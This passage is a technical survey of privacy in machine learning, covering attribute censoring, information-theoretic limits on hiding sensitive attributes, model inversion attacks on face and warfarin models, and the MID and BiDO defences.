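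Against adversarial censoring, de-censoring raised race inference on UTKFace from 53.28% to 59.38%, most of the way back to the uncensored 62.18%. On Places365 it raised inference from 12.56% to 19.71%. On FaceScrub it reached 40.37%, above the 33.65% the ordinary attack achieved without censoring. The ordinary attack had probably missed much of the identity information in the uncensored representation, though it is also possible that the censored representation held more. Song and Shmatikov did not report de-censoring results for uncensored representations, which would have shown which explanation was correct.

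De-censoring was less effective against the bottleneck models. Inference rose from 10.61% to 16.40% on FaceScrub, from 53.30% to 54.31% on UTKFace and from 2.29% to 3.10% on Places365. Song and Shmatikov attribute the difference to the β term, which discards information about the input that an adversary would have left in disguised form. This is good evidence for general forgetting, although de-censoring is a general attack and exploits nothing specific to the bottleneck, such as its random noise.

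### Attributes absent from the training data

Both methods need training examples that differ in the sensitive attribute. If everyone pictured in the training set is of the same race, the adversary can't learn to distinguish races, and I(Z;S) is zero for the training data whatever the encoder does.

A gender classifier can learn features that reveal race even when it is trained on faces of only one race. Song and Shmatikov's single-race classifiers revealed which of four races a test photograph showed about 61% to 62% of the time, compared with 62.18% for the classifier trained on all four races.

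They conclude that no known technique can censor such an attribute. This is true of methods that depend on examples of S, but the β term does not use S and could in principle remove features that reveal race. They did not report testing whether a general bottleneck would have lowered these figures.

Censoring a listed attribute can also leave others exposed. Stadler and colleagues trained models to predict each of 12 attributes of face photographs, such as whether the person is smiling, then used gradient reversal to censor the attribute that leaked most from each model. Its leakage fell, but for every task they found another attribute for which access to the representation improved the attacker's predictions by a larger factor than the model improved on guessing at its own task.

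### Reusing the weights

An attacker who has a model's weights can also exploit overlearning by retraining the model to predict a sensitive attribute. Song and Shmatikov tested this by keeping a trained network's early layers, attaching new output layers and training the result on between 2% and 10% as much data as the original training set. On FaceScrub, networks originally trained to predict gender and then retrained this way identified people 7 to 15 percentage points more accurately than networks trained from scratch on the same small set. On Health, the retrained networks had no consistent advantage.

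Censoring the last layers did little to stop this, because the attacker could start from an earlier one. Censoring the first layer with a moderate adversarial penalty removed the benefit of converting a network, since converted networks did at most half a point better than those trained from scratch. It also lowered performance on the gender task by 1.66 points. Doubling the penalty reduced the gender classifier to guessing, so the useful range of penalties was narrow.

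### Is overlearning intrinsic?

Song and Shmatikov conclude from these results that overlearning is intrinsic for some tasks and that censoring cannot prevent it. They suggest, for example, that there may be no set of features that reveals a face's gender but not its race or identity.

Places365 is a counterexample to any general version of this claim. The uncensored network had learned to tell kinds of place apart, and the bottleneck removed nearly all of that ability with little loss of performance, even when de-censoring was used to try to recover it. Overlearning there resulted from ordinary training, and a different objective could largely correct it. The claim concerns only some tasks, so one success does not refute it. But the evidence for the other tasks is that two methods failed, which cannot show that every method would.

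Taken literally, the example about faces is wrong, because a classifier's final answer is itself a representation. In UTKFace, where gender and race are almost uncorrelated, a single bit encoding gender reveals almost nothing about race. Stadler and colleagues prove more generally that if the input fully determines the label, some representation reveals nothing beyond the label. This is little help in split inference, since a phone that can compute the label doesn't need a server. They also prove that when labels are uncertain, as with judgements about whether a face is attractive, every useful representation must reveal something beyond the label.

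A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. A network may have to compute general features of faces to reach its answer, so that its earlier layers reveal race even if its last one need not. The similarity between the early layers of gender and race networks supports this, as does the damage done by heavily censoring early layers. Song and Shmatikov conjecture that varied training data leads a network to learn general features. Consistent with this, a gender classifier trained on photographs of 500 people moved further from its random starting point than one trained on the same number of photographs of 50 people.

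The strict claim does hold for one kind of task. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPER*, observe that a representation from which identity can be recovered perfectly must also reveal gender, because identity determines gender. A face recognition system can therefore hide gender only by losing some accuracy, and only for people the attacker has no labelled sample of. They removed gender from the representations of an existing face recognition network until the strongest of four kinds of attacker identified gender correctly at most 52.5% of the time. The system still accepted 82.4% of genuine matches, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method.

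### Evidence from newer encoders

Song and Shmatikov's models were small even for 2019. The face classifiers had three convolutional layers and took images of 50 by 50 pixels, and the Places365 and PIPA models were built on AlexNet, a design from 2012. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have directly rerun the seven comparisons on modern encoders, but several recent experiments are relevant to the same questions.

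Overlearning still occurs in recent models. Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues (2026), in *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident*, examined 11 models that recognise people by their voice, gaze, gait or typing. Gender could be inferred from the representations of two voice models 86.1% and 94.8% of the time. For the first, an adversarially trained encoder and decoder applied to the finished representations cut this to 52.1%, while the recognition error rate rose only from 0.90% to 0.97%. Typing models leaked less to begin with, but the leakage was harder to remove, so the amount a model leaks is a poor guide to how easily the leakage can be removed. For one typing model, the same method raised gender inference from 62.7% to 65.2% and also made recognition worse.

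The closest modern relative of Moyer and colleagues' method is that of Simai and colleagues, which also gives a decoder both Z and S. It doesn't penalise information about the input in general, so it is meant to remove only the attribute. Simai and colleagues applied it to short biographies, with profession as the task and gender as the attribute. From BERT's unmodified representations, a classifier could predict gender more than 99% of the time and profession about 80.5% of the time. After removal, gender accuracy was about 56%, compared with 53.7% for guessing, and profession accuracy was about 74%. With DeepSeek-7B, a much larger language model, gender accuracy fell to about 57% and profession accuracy fell from 84.8% to 76.3%.

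Akbari and colleagues used the same biographies to test whether the loss of accuracy depends on the model. When their method could use the profession labels, it removed gender from DeepSeek's representations with only a mild loss of accuracy, but the loss was greater for BERT. They infer that the trade-off reflects the dependencies a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a link between gender and profession in the world. If so, a failure on a small network does not prove that a task is inseparable from an attribute. But all of these newer methods edit the output of an encoder that has already been trained. They show that a good representation without the attribute can exist, but not whether a modern encoder could learn one from the start, in its early layers as well as its last.

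## How much accuracy complete forgetting must cost

A defence may fail because the method is poor or because the goal is impossible, and the experiments on tweets and faces did not always show which. If the label and the sensitive attribute are correlated, that correlation alone sets a calculable limit on the accuracy of any method that forgets the attribute completely.

Suppose the label Y and the attribute S are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and agree for 90% of people. Then Y is 1 for 90% of people with S = 1 and for 10% of people with S = 0. A perfect predictor outputs Y, so anyone who sees its output can guess S with 90% accuracy.

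Now suppose the prediction must be independent of S. It has to equal 1 equally often in both groups, for some share q of people. In group 1 the true share is 0.9, and only mistakes can make the predicted share differ from it, so the error rate there is at least |0.9 − q|. In group 0 it is at least |q − 0.1|. Adding the two gives

error in group 1 + error in group 0 ≥ |0.9 − q| + |q − 0.1| ≥ 0.8

The groups are the same size, so the overall error rate is at least 40% and accuracy is at most 60%. This holds even if the input determines the label.

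A representation with three values reaches the limit:

| | Z = "label 1" | Z = "label 0" | Z = "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10% of people, all with label 1 | 10%, all with label 0 | 80%, all with label 1 |
| Group 0 | 10% of people, all with label 1 | 10%, all with label 0 | 80%, all with label 0 |

Each value of Z is equally common in both groups, so Z contains no information about S. A predictor that uses Z is right about the first 20% of people and right half the time about the rest, so its overall accuracy is 60%.

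The encoder needs the attribute to build this representation, because it treats people with the same label differently depending on their group. Suppose instead that the input reveals only the label, and the predictor outputs 1 with probability a for people with label 1 and probability b for people with label 0. It then outputs 1 for a share 0.9a + 0.1b of one group and 0.1a + 0.9b of the other. These shares are equal only if a = b, in which case the output ignores the label and accuracy falls to 50%.

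The protection also works only against observers who see Z alone. Someone who later learns the true label of a person marked "unsure" can then infer that person's group with certainty.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the general result in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. The paper is about fairness, which is often taken to require that a model give two groups favourable predictions at the same rate. If a model does this, its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between the groups' true rates of label 1 (the base-rate gap). This holds for any two-valued label and attribute. If the predicted rates may differ by g, the minimum falls by g.

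In the 90% example, task accuracy is therefore at most 60% + g/2, and an attacker who sees only the prediction can guess S with accuracy 50% + g/2. For every percentage point of task accuracy above 60%, the attacker's accuracy is at least one point further above chance.

### A bound in terms of the attacker

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, proved a related bound for an attacker who sees the representation:

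Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ ½ (√D − √ADV)², provided that ADV ≤ D

- Err₀ and Err₁ are the task error rates in the two groups.
- ADV is the attacker's advantage: how much more often the best possible attacker guesses "group 1" for people in group 1 than for people in group 0. It is 0 for a useless attack and 1 for a perfect one. With equal groups, the best attack accuracy is (1 + ADV)/2.
- D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label's distributions in the two groups. It equals the number of bits the label would reveal about S if the groups were the same size, so it runs from 0 to 1.

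The bound applies when the label and attribute are both binary and the predictor and attacker use only Z. It holds for any training method and any group sizes, even if the input does not determine the label.

The proof relies on three distances that must add up to at least the distance between the two groups' true labels: from the true labels in group 0 to the predictions in group 0, from those predictions to the predictions in group 1, and from there to the true labels in group 1. The error rates limit the first and last distances, and the attacker's advantage limits the middle one. If the attacker learns little, the errors must account for most of the distance between the groups' true labels.

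In the 90% example D is 0.53, so with no leakage the error rates must add up to at least 0.27, an average of 13%. The true minimum average is 40%, so the bound correctly shows that some accuracy must be lost but greatly understates how much. Zhao and Gordon use the same argument with a different measure of distance and get exactly 40%.

If the label and attribute are uncorrelated, D is zero and the bound requires no loss of accuracy. If the input also determines the label, complete forgetting need not reduce accuracy, because the encoder can output only the label. If the input leaves the label uncertain, forgetting can still reduce accuracy. For example, if the photographs of one group are too blurred to classify, the best predictor gives everyone in that group the same answer. Any other answer reveals that a person belongs to the other group, even if both groups have the same mix of labels.

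Hiding everything except the label is harder still. For uncertain labels, Stadler and colleagues also give a lower bound on how much else must leak. If a representation raises the accuracy of predicting the label from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6, then an attacker who already knows the true label can guess some attribute at least 1.6 times as accurately by also seeing the representation. The theorem does not identify the attribute, which may be unimportant.

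### Nine methods on census records and faces

Zhao, Tian and colleagues compared nine methods on two datasets, repeating each experiment ten times. One task was to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other was to predict gender from UTKFace photographs. The table shows Zhao and Gordon's result applied to the numbers of people in each category. Overall error is lowest when the predicted rate matches the larger group's true rate, which puts all the unavoidable errors in the smaller group.

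| Task | Attribute | Rate of label 1 in each group | Minimum error with no leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Gender | 31.2% and 11.4% | 6.5% |
| Income | Over 35 or not | 35.4% and 12.1% | 10.6% |
| Income | Education, two levels | 33.9% and 17.2% | 7.6% |
| Gender | White or not | 45.7% and 49.3% | 1.5% |
| Gender | Over 35 or not | 36.0% and 54.4% | 6.7% |

No method both hid the attribute well and kept its accuracy. The adversarial methods generally had the best trade-offs. Among them, gradient reversal was more stable than two others, which lost a lot of accuracy when the censoring weight was large. Two methods based on differential privacy, which isn't designed to hide an attribute of the input, did worse. They added either so much noise that task accuracy also fell or so little that the attribute remained.

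These results are consistent with the bound but hardly test it. For income and gender, the bound requires the two groups' error rates to add up to at least about 2 percentage points. Zhao and Gordon's ordinary classifier had a total of 27.5 points on the same census data.

Zhao, Tian and colleagues also derived a minimum error rate for any attacker from H(S|Z), the uncertainty about S given Z. When Z reveals nothing about a balanced attribute, their formula guarantees an error rate of only 19%, although the true minimum is 50%. In their experiments, they replaced H(S|Z) with the loss of the best adversary they trained. That loss can be higher than H(S|Z), so the resulting figures are estimates that may overstate the protection.

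### The privacy funnel

The bounds above start from a known task. Sometimes a person wants to release data that will be useful for purposes nobody has listed, while keeping one fact private. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, formulated this as an optimisation problem:

minimise I(Z;S), subject to I(Z;X) ≥ R

They call the funnel the opposite of the information bottleneck. It penalises information about the attribute and treats information about the rest of the input as useful, whereas the bottleneck penalises information about the whole input.

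The bottleneck and the funnel differ for the input made of a task bit and an independent private bit. The bottleneck must keep at least 1 bit about the label, whereas the funnel must keep at least 1 bit about the input.

| What Z reveals | I(Z;X) | I(Z;Y) | I(Z;S) | Bottleneck | Funnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 2 | 1 | 1 | Allowed | Allowed |
| The task bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | Best | Best |
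| The private bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Whether the bits match | 1 | 0 | 0 | Not allowed | Best |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The task bit is an optimal solution to both problems, but a representation that is useless for the task is equally good for the funnel. If the label were the private bit, the bottleneck's solution would keep that bit, while the funnel's solutions would not change. If there were a third bit, unrelated to the other two, it would be kept under the funnel but dropped under the bottleneck.

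Makhdoumi and colleagues also proved that a small I(Z;S) limits any attacker's average success. The guarantee is loose, because at 0.01 nats of leakage it still allows an attacker's accuracy to rise by up to 28 percentage points.

### When zero leakage leaves something useful

*Bottleneck Problems* (2020), which analyses the bottleneck and the funnel together, uses the term "perfect privacy" for a representation that reveals something about the input but nothing about the sensitive attribute. Revealing whether the two bits match is enough to meet this definition. Zhong and colleagues also require Z to carry information about the label.

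They use an algebraic condition from earlier work to decide when this is possible. The condition requires a way to shift probability from some inputs to others that changes the mix of labels but not the mix of attributes. In the 90% example, an input that reveals only the label does not meet the condition, because any shift between the two labels also changes the mix of groups. An input that reveals both the label and the group does meet it, because probability can move from label 1 to label 0 within one group.

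How much useful information can survive is a separate question. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, answered it for two-valued labels and attributes that the input fully determines. With no leakage, the most information Z can hold about the label is

H(Y) − (base-rate gap) × H(S)

In the 90% example this is 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 bits, which the three-valued representation achieves. At the other extreme, a representation that keeps the whole label must leak at least I(S;Y), which is 0.53 bits here. An encoder that chooses at random between two such representations can reach any point on the line between them.

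Zhong and colleagues give an example with four equally likely inputs in two pairs. The sensitive attribute S identifies an input's pair but not its position within the pair. The label has two possible values, and the probability of one of them is 0.4 for the first input and 0.2 for the second in the first pair, and 0.3 and 0.1 in the second pair. Releasing only the position reveals nothing about S and keeps about 0.039 of the input's 0.050 bits of information about the label, or 78%.

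The paper's contribution is an algorithm for the harder case in which I(Z;X) also has a tight limit. On this example, it kept leakage at zero to within numerical precision, with a fairly small loss of label information compared with ordinary bottleneck methods. Those methods mostly leaked about as much information about S as they kept about the label. The algorithm needs a complete table of the probabilities of every input, label and attribute, which nobody has for photographs.

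### Separating avoidable losses

Penalising all information about the input can reduce accuracy more than the correlation requires. The three-valued representation holds 0.2 bits about the label but 0.47 bits about the input, because the encoder uses the attribute to decide whom to mark "unsure". If training also applies a penalty of more than about 0.43 per bit of information about the input, an empty representation scores better. Accuracy then falls from 60% to 50%, although the three-valued representation already leaked nothing about the attribute.

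Zhao and Gordon's experiment on census records shows a similar loss in practice. They trained an income classifier against an adversary that guessed gender, and varied the weight on the adversary.

| Adversary weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Gap between the groups' predicted rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8 points | 19.0 points |
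| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

A weight of 5 removed five-sixths of the gap and raised the error by 0.9 points. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and hardly reduced the gap further. A cheaper way to reach the same gap would be to use the weight-5 model for a random seven-eighths of people and answer "under $50,000" for everyone else. The error would be about 17.6%, so at least 2.5 points of the heavier model's error were avoidable. (The gap measures only what the prediction reveals. The representation may reveal more.)

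Some of the remaining error has nothing to do with privacy. Zhao, Dan and colleagues used their limits to test four methods on the same kind of census data, and concluded that all four fell short of the best possible trade-off. Their adversarially trained network held 0.202 bits about income, compared with a limit of 0.628 bits at zero leakage. But that limit assumes a census record determines a person's income, which it doesn't. The same network without censoring held 0.216 bits, so censoring accounted for very little of the shortfall.

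The leakage is better evidence that the method is crude. The censored network leaked 0.068 bits about gender, more than the 0.037 bits the true income label would reveal, even though the network held much less information about income than the label itself does.

Leakage can also vary widely for the same amount of disclosure. Makhdoumi and colleagues took census records of age, gender and education and tried to disclose as much about them as possible while hiding age and income. Their algorithm starts with the exact data and repeatedly merges the two values whose merger removes the most information about the private attributes. They also ran a version that kept leakage high, and plotted the leakage from both versions at equal levels of disclosure. A mapping chosen without regard to privacy could fall anywhere between the two curves.

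The same reasoning applies to Akbari and colleagues' skewed tweets, where removing race cut sentiment accuracy from 72.4% to 57.8%. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, the 80/20 skew makes the base-rate gap 0.6, and no method that fully hides race can exceed 70% accuracy on tweets with the same skew. The correlation between race and sentiment therefore makes some loss unavoidable, but it does not by itself explain a drop to 57.8%.

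## Penalising the information a prediction carries about its input

The limits on hiding a sensitive attribute apply when someone observes a model's output for one person's input. A model inversion attacker has no such input and tries to reconstruct data such as people's faces from the trained model. *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Mutual Information Regularization* (Wang, Zhang and Jia, 2020) proposes a defence called MID (Mutual Information Regularization based Defense). It penalises the information a model's prediction carries about its input and needs no list of sensitive attributes.

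### Searching a generator for a face

Zhang and Jia had earlier helped to develop generative model inversion, one of the attacks that MID was meant to stop. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the attacker has the target model's weights and a collection of public photographs of other people. The attack has three steps.

1. The attacker uses the public photographs to train a generator G, a network that turns a list of random numbers v into a picture of a face. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, and the generator learns to fool it. Training also rewards the generator for producing faces that the target model represents differently, since otherwise the model could not distinguish good candidates from bad ones.
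2. The attacker picks a person and a random v, generates a face and runs the target model on it. Using the model's weights, the attacker calculates how to change v so as to lower −100 log C(G(v)) − D(G(v)). Here C is the target model's probability for the chosen person, and D is the discriminator's score for realism.
3. After 1,500 such changes from each of five starting points, the attacker keeps the face to which the target model gives the highest probability.

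An older attack adjusted the pixels directly, without a generator. It produced meaningless patterns when used against deep networks, but the target models still classified them as the right person.

The target model is therefore unreliable for measuring success, so attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigns to the targeted person. Zhang and colleagues used an evaluation classifier that recognised the 1,000 people in their private dataset with 96% accuracy. The generator search had attack accuracies of 28%, 44% and 46% against three face recognition models. The older attack scored 0% against all three, and guessing would score 0.1%.

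A separate evaluation classifier can make the same kind of mistake as the target model. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) showed each reconstruction to Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose AI model, along with four real photographs of the target, and asked whether it showed the same person. In one experiment with a more recent generator attack, the evaluation classifier accepted 91.4% of the reconstructions but Gemini accepted only 28.4%. Gemini accepted 93.8% of genuine pairs, so strictness alone does not explain the difference. A high attack accuracy may therefore overstate how many faces a person would recognise.

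### Two ways to lower the penalty

MID trains a model to minimise

task loss + λ I(X;Ŷ)

where Ŷ is the model's whole output. For a classifier, this is the probability it gives to each label, which can reveal more about a photograph than the top label alone. The penalty has two parts:

I(X;Ŷ) = H(Ŷ) − H(Ŷ|X)

The first part is the variety of outputs across all inputs, and the second is the randomness in the output for a fixed input. Training can lower the penalty by giving different inputs similar outputs or by making the output for each input more random.

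Suppose a model distinguishes Alice from Bob and there are four equally likely photographs, two of each.

| Model's output | H(Ŷ) | H(Ŷ\|X) | I(X;Ŷ) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different probability for each photograph | 2 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| One probability for both photographs of a person | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| One of two probabilities for that person, chosen at random | 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
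| One probability per person, but the wrong person's 10% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 90% |
| The same probability for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

In the second row, the penalty is lower because the predictions vary less, and in the third because they are more random. Both changes hide which photograph of Alice the model received without affecting accuracy. But if the prediction carries less than 1 bit about the input, the model has to make mistakes. The penalty applies even to the information needed to tell people apart, so it conflicts with the task, which later defences tried to avoid.

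Wang and colleagues observed both effects in a network trained on FaceScrub photographs. As they raised λ, the outputs for different photographs of the same person became more alike, and the output for a single photograph varied more from one run to the next.

The second effect gives less protection than the formula suggests, because I(X;Ŷ) measures what an observer can learn from one noisy output. An attacker who can query the model repeatedly with the same input can average out the noise, and one who has the weights can switch it off. Training with noise may still leave a model that is harder to invert.

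### Versions for three kinds of model

Computing I(X;Ŷ) exactly is impractical for most real tasks, so Wang and colleagues use a different approximation for each kind of model.

A linear regression always gives the same prediction for the same input, which leaves only H(Ŷ) to reduce. The estimate of H(Ŷ) adds together bell curves of width σ, one centred on the prediction for each person in the training data. The penalty is the average of −log p(ŷ), where p(ŷ) is the height of the combined curve at a person's own prediction. The penalty is low when many predictions lie close together. For two people, moving their predictions from far apart to the same point lowers it by 1 bit.

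This estimate measures how closely the predictions cluster, which is not quite the same as how much they reveal. Halving every coefficient of the regression would lower the penalty, but anyone who knew about the change could double the predictions and recover the original ones. If the model added noise of width σ to its predictions, the estimate would equal the information leaked, up to a constant, but the model adds no such noise.

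Decision trees are also deterministic. The usual algorithm, ID3, builds a tree by repeatedly choosing the feature that best separates the labels. MID subtracts λH(Ŷ) from each feature's score. A split that leads to "yes" for half the people has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that leads to "yes" for a tenth has 0.47 bits. At λ = 0.5, the even split's score before the penalty must be about 0.27 higher than the other's for it to be chosen. The tree therefore tends to give more people the same answer.

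For neural networks, Wang and colleagues make an intermediate layer random and penalise its representation Z instead of the output. The network computes Ŷ from Z alone, so the data processing inequality gives

I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Z)

Lowering I(X;Z) therefore lowers an upper bound on I(X;Ŷ). This objective is the information bottleneck, which MID optimises with Alemi and colleagues' variational method. For neural networks, MID is a new use of an existing technique. The bound can be much higher than I(X;Ŷ), in which case training also penalises details that the later layers would have discarded anyway.

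### The argument about differential privacy

Wang and colleagues also argue that differential privacy cannot stop model inversion without making the model useless. The evidence goes back to *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), which described the first model inversion attack. The attack targeted a linear regression that predicts a patient's dose of the blood thinner warfarin from age, race, weight, two genes and other facts. The attacker wanted to learn which variant of a gene a particular patient had, which is a form of attribute inference.

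The attacker knows the patient's correct dose and some background facts, and tries each possible gene variant in the model. Variants score highly if they are common and lead to a prediction close to the known dose. For one gene, this gave the right answer up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for guessing. For the other gene, it did no better than guessing.

When Fredrikson and colleagues trained the regression with differential privacy at ε = 1, the attacker's advantage on the first gene fell from 22 percentage points to about 5. But the noise made the doses less accurate. In simulated clinical trials, private models with ε of 5 or less raised the risk of death or other serious harm by up to 26% compared with giving every patient the same starting dose. *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression* (2015) describes a method that gave more accurate private models on the same data, but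 those models were easier to invert.

Zhang and colleagues found it hard to train a useful face recognition model with differential privacy, so they tested the defence on handwritten digits. Even at ε = 0.1, their attack did better than a method that used only public images. Tightening ε from 1 to 0.1 sometimes helped the attacker. They suggest that limiting what a model learns from single examples may push it towards the general features of a class, which the attacker wants. *GAMIN* (2019) reports another inversion attack that differential privacy did not prevent.

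To explain these results, Wang and colleagues compare two ways of training a model. One uses n real records. The other uses n records in which the sensitive attribute has no relationship to anything else, so the model cannot learn one. If an attacker does better with the first model than with the second, there must be some detectable difference between them. Wang and colleagues prove that

attacker's gain ≤ 2p − 1

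where p is the best possible chance of telling which kind of data a model came from, and 0.5 means guessing.

Differential privacy limits p, because changing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε (ignoring δ). But the two datasets may differ in all n records, and the factor for n changes is e^(nε). This gives

attacker's gain ≤ (e^(nε) − 1) / (e^(nε) + 1)

The warfarin model had 2,644 training patients. Guaranteeing that the attacker gains at most 10 percentage points would require an ε of about 0.00008. At ε = 1, the formula does not rule out an almost perfect attack. For the upper limit on the attacker's gain to approach zero as the dataset grows, ε must shrink faster than 1/n. A model trained that privately would be useless, because replacing the entire dataset would hardly change it.

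The derivation assumes that the two datasets almost certainly have no records in common, which is plausible for photographs and other detailed data. Wang and colleagues describe the bound on p as tight and infer that differential privacy cannot stop the attack at any useful setting. That does not follow from tightness alone, which means only that some private training method could leak that much on some data. Others may leak far less. The private warfarin regression cut the attacker's advantage by about three-quarters at an ε more than 10,000 times larger than the formula requires. Fredrikson and colleagues also tested a second private method, which released a noisy version of the dataset. It leaked more about the first gene than the regression did at the same ε, so ε alone does not determine how well an inversion attack works.

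The argument also does not weaken the guarantee of differential privacy. Joining the warfarin study still reveals little about a patient, because the model would be nearly the same without that patient's record. The attacker uses a relationship between genes and doses that any large study would find. Ten specialists in differential privacy argue in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021) that such conclusions do not violate privacy. They give the example of a smoker whom others can judge to be at higher risk of cancer because past studies linked smoking to cancer, and point out that if this violated the smoker's privacy, most of science would violate privacy too.

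Wang and colleagues take the opposite view, that a defence should protect everyone in the population the data came from. Their main example is face recognition, where recovering someone's face harms that person whether or not the recovered picture was in the training data.

The smoking example is a poor fit for face recognition, where the "population" behind each label is one person. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that features recovered by model inversion usually describe a whole class and not the training data in particular, unless the training sample is the entire class. A face recognition model comes close to this exception, since everything it learns about the label "Alice" comes from Alice's own photographs.

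Differential privacy applied to single photographs protects a person only weakly. The 1,000 people in Zhang and colleagues' data had 30 photographs each on average, so a guarantee of ε = 1 per photograph becomes ε = 30 for all of an average person's photographs together. Under a strong guarantee for all 30, replacing them with a stranger's photographs would hardly change the model, so the model could not recognise that person. For this task, privacy conflicts with usefulness regardless of the 1/n bound.

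### Six experiments

Wang and colleagues tested MID against attacks on all three kinds of model.

| Target model | Data | What the attacker uses | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Warfarin patients | Predictions, the patient's dose and background facts | A gene variant |
| Decision tree | Survey of 553 people about steak and risk-taking | Predictions and the person's other answers | The answer to a question about infidelity |
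| Decision tree | Same survey | As above, plus the number of training examples on each path through the tree | Same answer |
| Neural network | FaceScrub, 530 people | Output probabilities, and a second network trained to turn them back into photographs | The photograph behind an output |
| Neural network | CIFAR-10, small pictures of animals and vehicles | How the outputs change when the model learns from new data | The new data |
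| Neural network | CelebA, photographs of celebrities | The model's weights and the generator search | A person's face |

They varied λ for MID and ε for differentially private training, then compared how well the attack worked at similar levels of task performance. MID had the better trade-off in all six experiments. For decision trees, they also tested a defence that controls how early the tree uses the sensitive answer. That defence beat MID only occasionally, for example when the tree was most accurate, and it protects only the answers listed as sensitive.

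A model's owner could stop attacks on output probabilities by publishing only the top label. This would not affect accuracy, but users would lose the probabilities, which tell them how far to trust each answer. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. At the same level of resistance to attack, MID usually damaged calibration much less than differential privacy did. Rounding the probabilities or adding random noise to them did not stop the attacks.

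For the generator search on CelebA, Wang and colleagues chose settings that gave the two defended models similar accuracy, 80.8% for MID and 81.4% for differential privacy. Faces reconstructed from the differentially private model still had many of the target's features, while those from the MID model looked like different people.

This shows that MID can be the better choice when the owner insists on about 80% accuracy. It is weaker evidence about differential privacy at settings that give a meaningful guarantee. Zhang and colleagues had trouble training private face recognition models, so one with 81.4% accuracy probably had a very large ε and little noise.

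MID does not guarantee protection against inversion, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it improves the trade-off without preventing the attack. They also tested it with existing attacks that they had not adapted to MID. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) used a more recent attack on FaceScrub and measured an attack accuracy of 39.1% against MID and 88.2% against an undefended model. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) adjusted the attack and raised its accuracy against MID to 59.0%.

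### Leakage about people outside the training data

Wang and colleagues found that model inversion attacks generally worked about equally well on people inside and outside the training data. This suggests that memorisation of training records, a common explanation for leakage, is not the main cause of model inversion. In the warfarin data, the model had never processed the test patients' records, so it could not have memorised them. It had learned how genes and doses are related, and the same relationship held for those patients.

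*Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) shows that overfitting, or fitting the training data more closely than new data, can be enough to allow membership inference and sometimes attribute inference, but that neither attack requires it. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) reports that inversion attacks on classifiers leaked information about the wider population.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the more a model relies on a sensitive feature for its predictions, the more an attacker can learn about that feature from the model. In their experiments, larger training sets and dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, generally made models both more reliant on such features and easier to invert. A technique that reduces memorisation can therefore make inversion easier.

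This makes the defender's task harder. A model can often forget memorised details with little loss of accuracy, because they don't help with new inputs, but its accuracy usually depends on relationships that hold for the whole population. In all of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the more accurate models were easier to attack, whatever the defence.

Their finding is weaker evidence for faces than for warfarin. A face recognition model's test photographs show the same people as its training photographs, so a reconstruction based on a memorised picture of Alice would probably also resemble her test photographs. The generator search was also an exception to the general pattern, because its reconstructions were closer to the training photographs than to the test ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger network in that experiment had overfitted, or that an attack using the weights can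 detect differences that weaker attacks miss.

Fredrikson and colleagues had also found that, without differential privacy, the attacker in the warfarin study identified the first gene about 3 percentage points more often for training patients than for others. A difference remained on average when they divided the patients in 100 other ways. Memorisation may explain those 3 points, but most of the attacker's 22-point advantage over guessing also applied to patients outside the training data.

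## Forgetting the input at every layer while holding on to the label

The penalty in MID, Wang and colleagues' defence, conflicts with the task because a useful prediction has to depend on its input. *Bilateral Dependency Optimization* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2022) addresses this conflict with a defence called BiDO, which penalises the hidden layers' dependence on the input and rewards their dependence on the label.

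To demonstrate the conflict, they trained a face recognition model with a penalty on the dependence between its input and its output. With a penalty weight of 5, test accuracy was about 85%, roughly a point below that of an undefended model. With a weight of 20, it was about 0.15%, hardly better than picking one of the 1,000 people at random. They measured dependence with constrained covariance instead of mutual information, so they tested the idea behind MID rather than MID itself. The result at a weight of 5 shows that a moderate penalty need not reduce accuracy much.

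### The BiDO loss

For a network with representations Z₁ to Z_M at its M hidden layers, BiDO minimises

task loss + λₓ Σⱼ d(X,Zⱼ) − λ_y Σⱼ d(Zⱼ,Y)

where d is a measure of dependence. If d were mutual information, the two terms for each layer would form an information bottleneck, which MID also uses for neural networks. BiDO applies the terms at several layers, rewards information about the label separately from the task loss, and calculates d directly from a batch of examples. It adds no noise to the representations.

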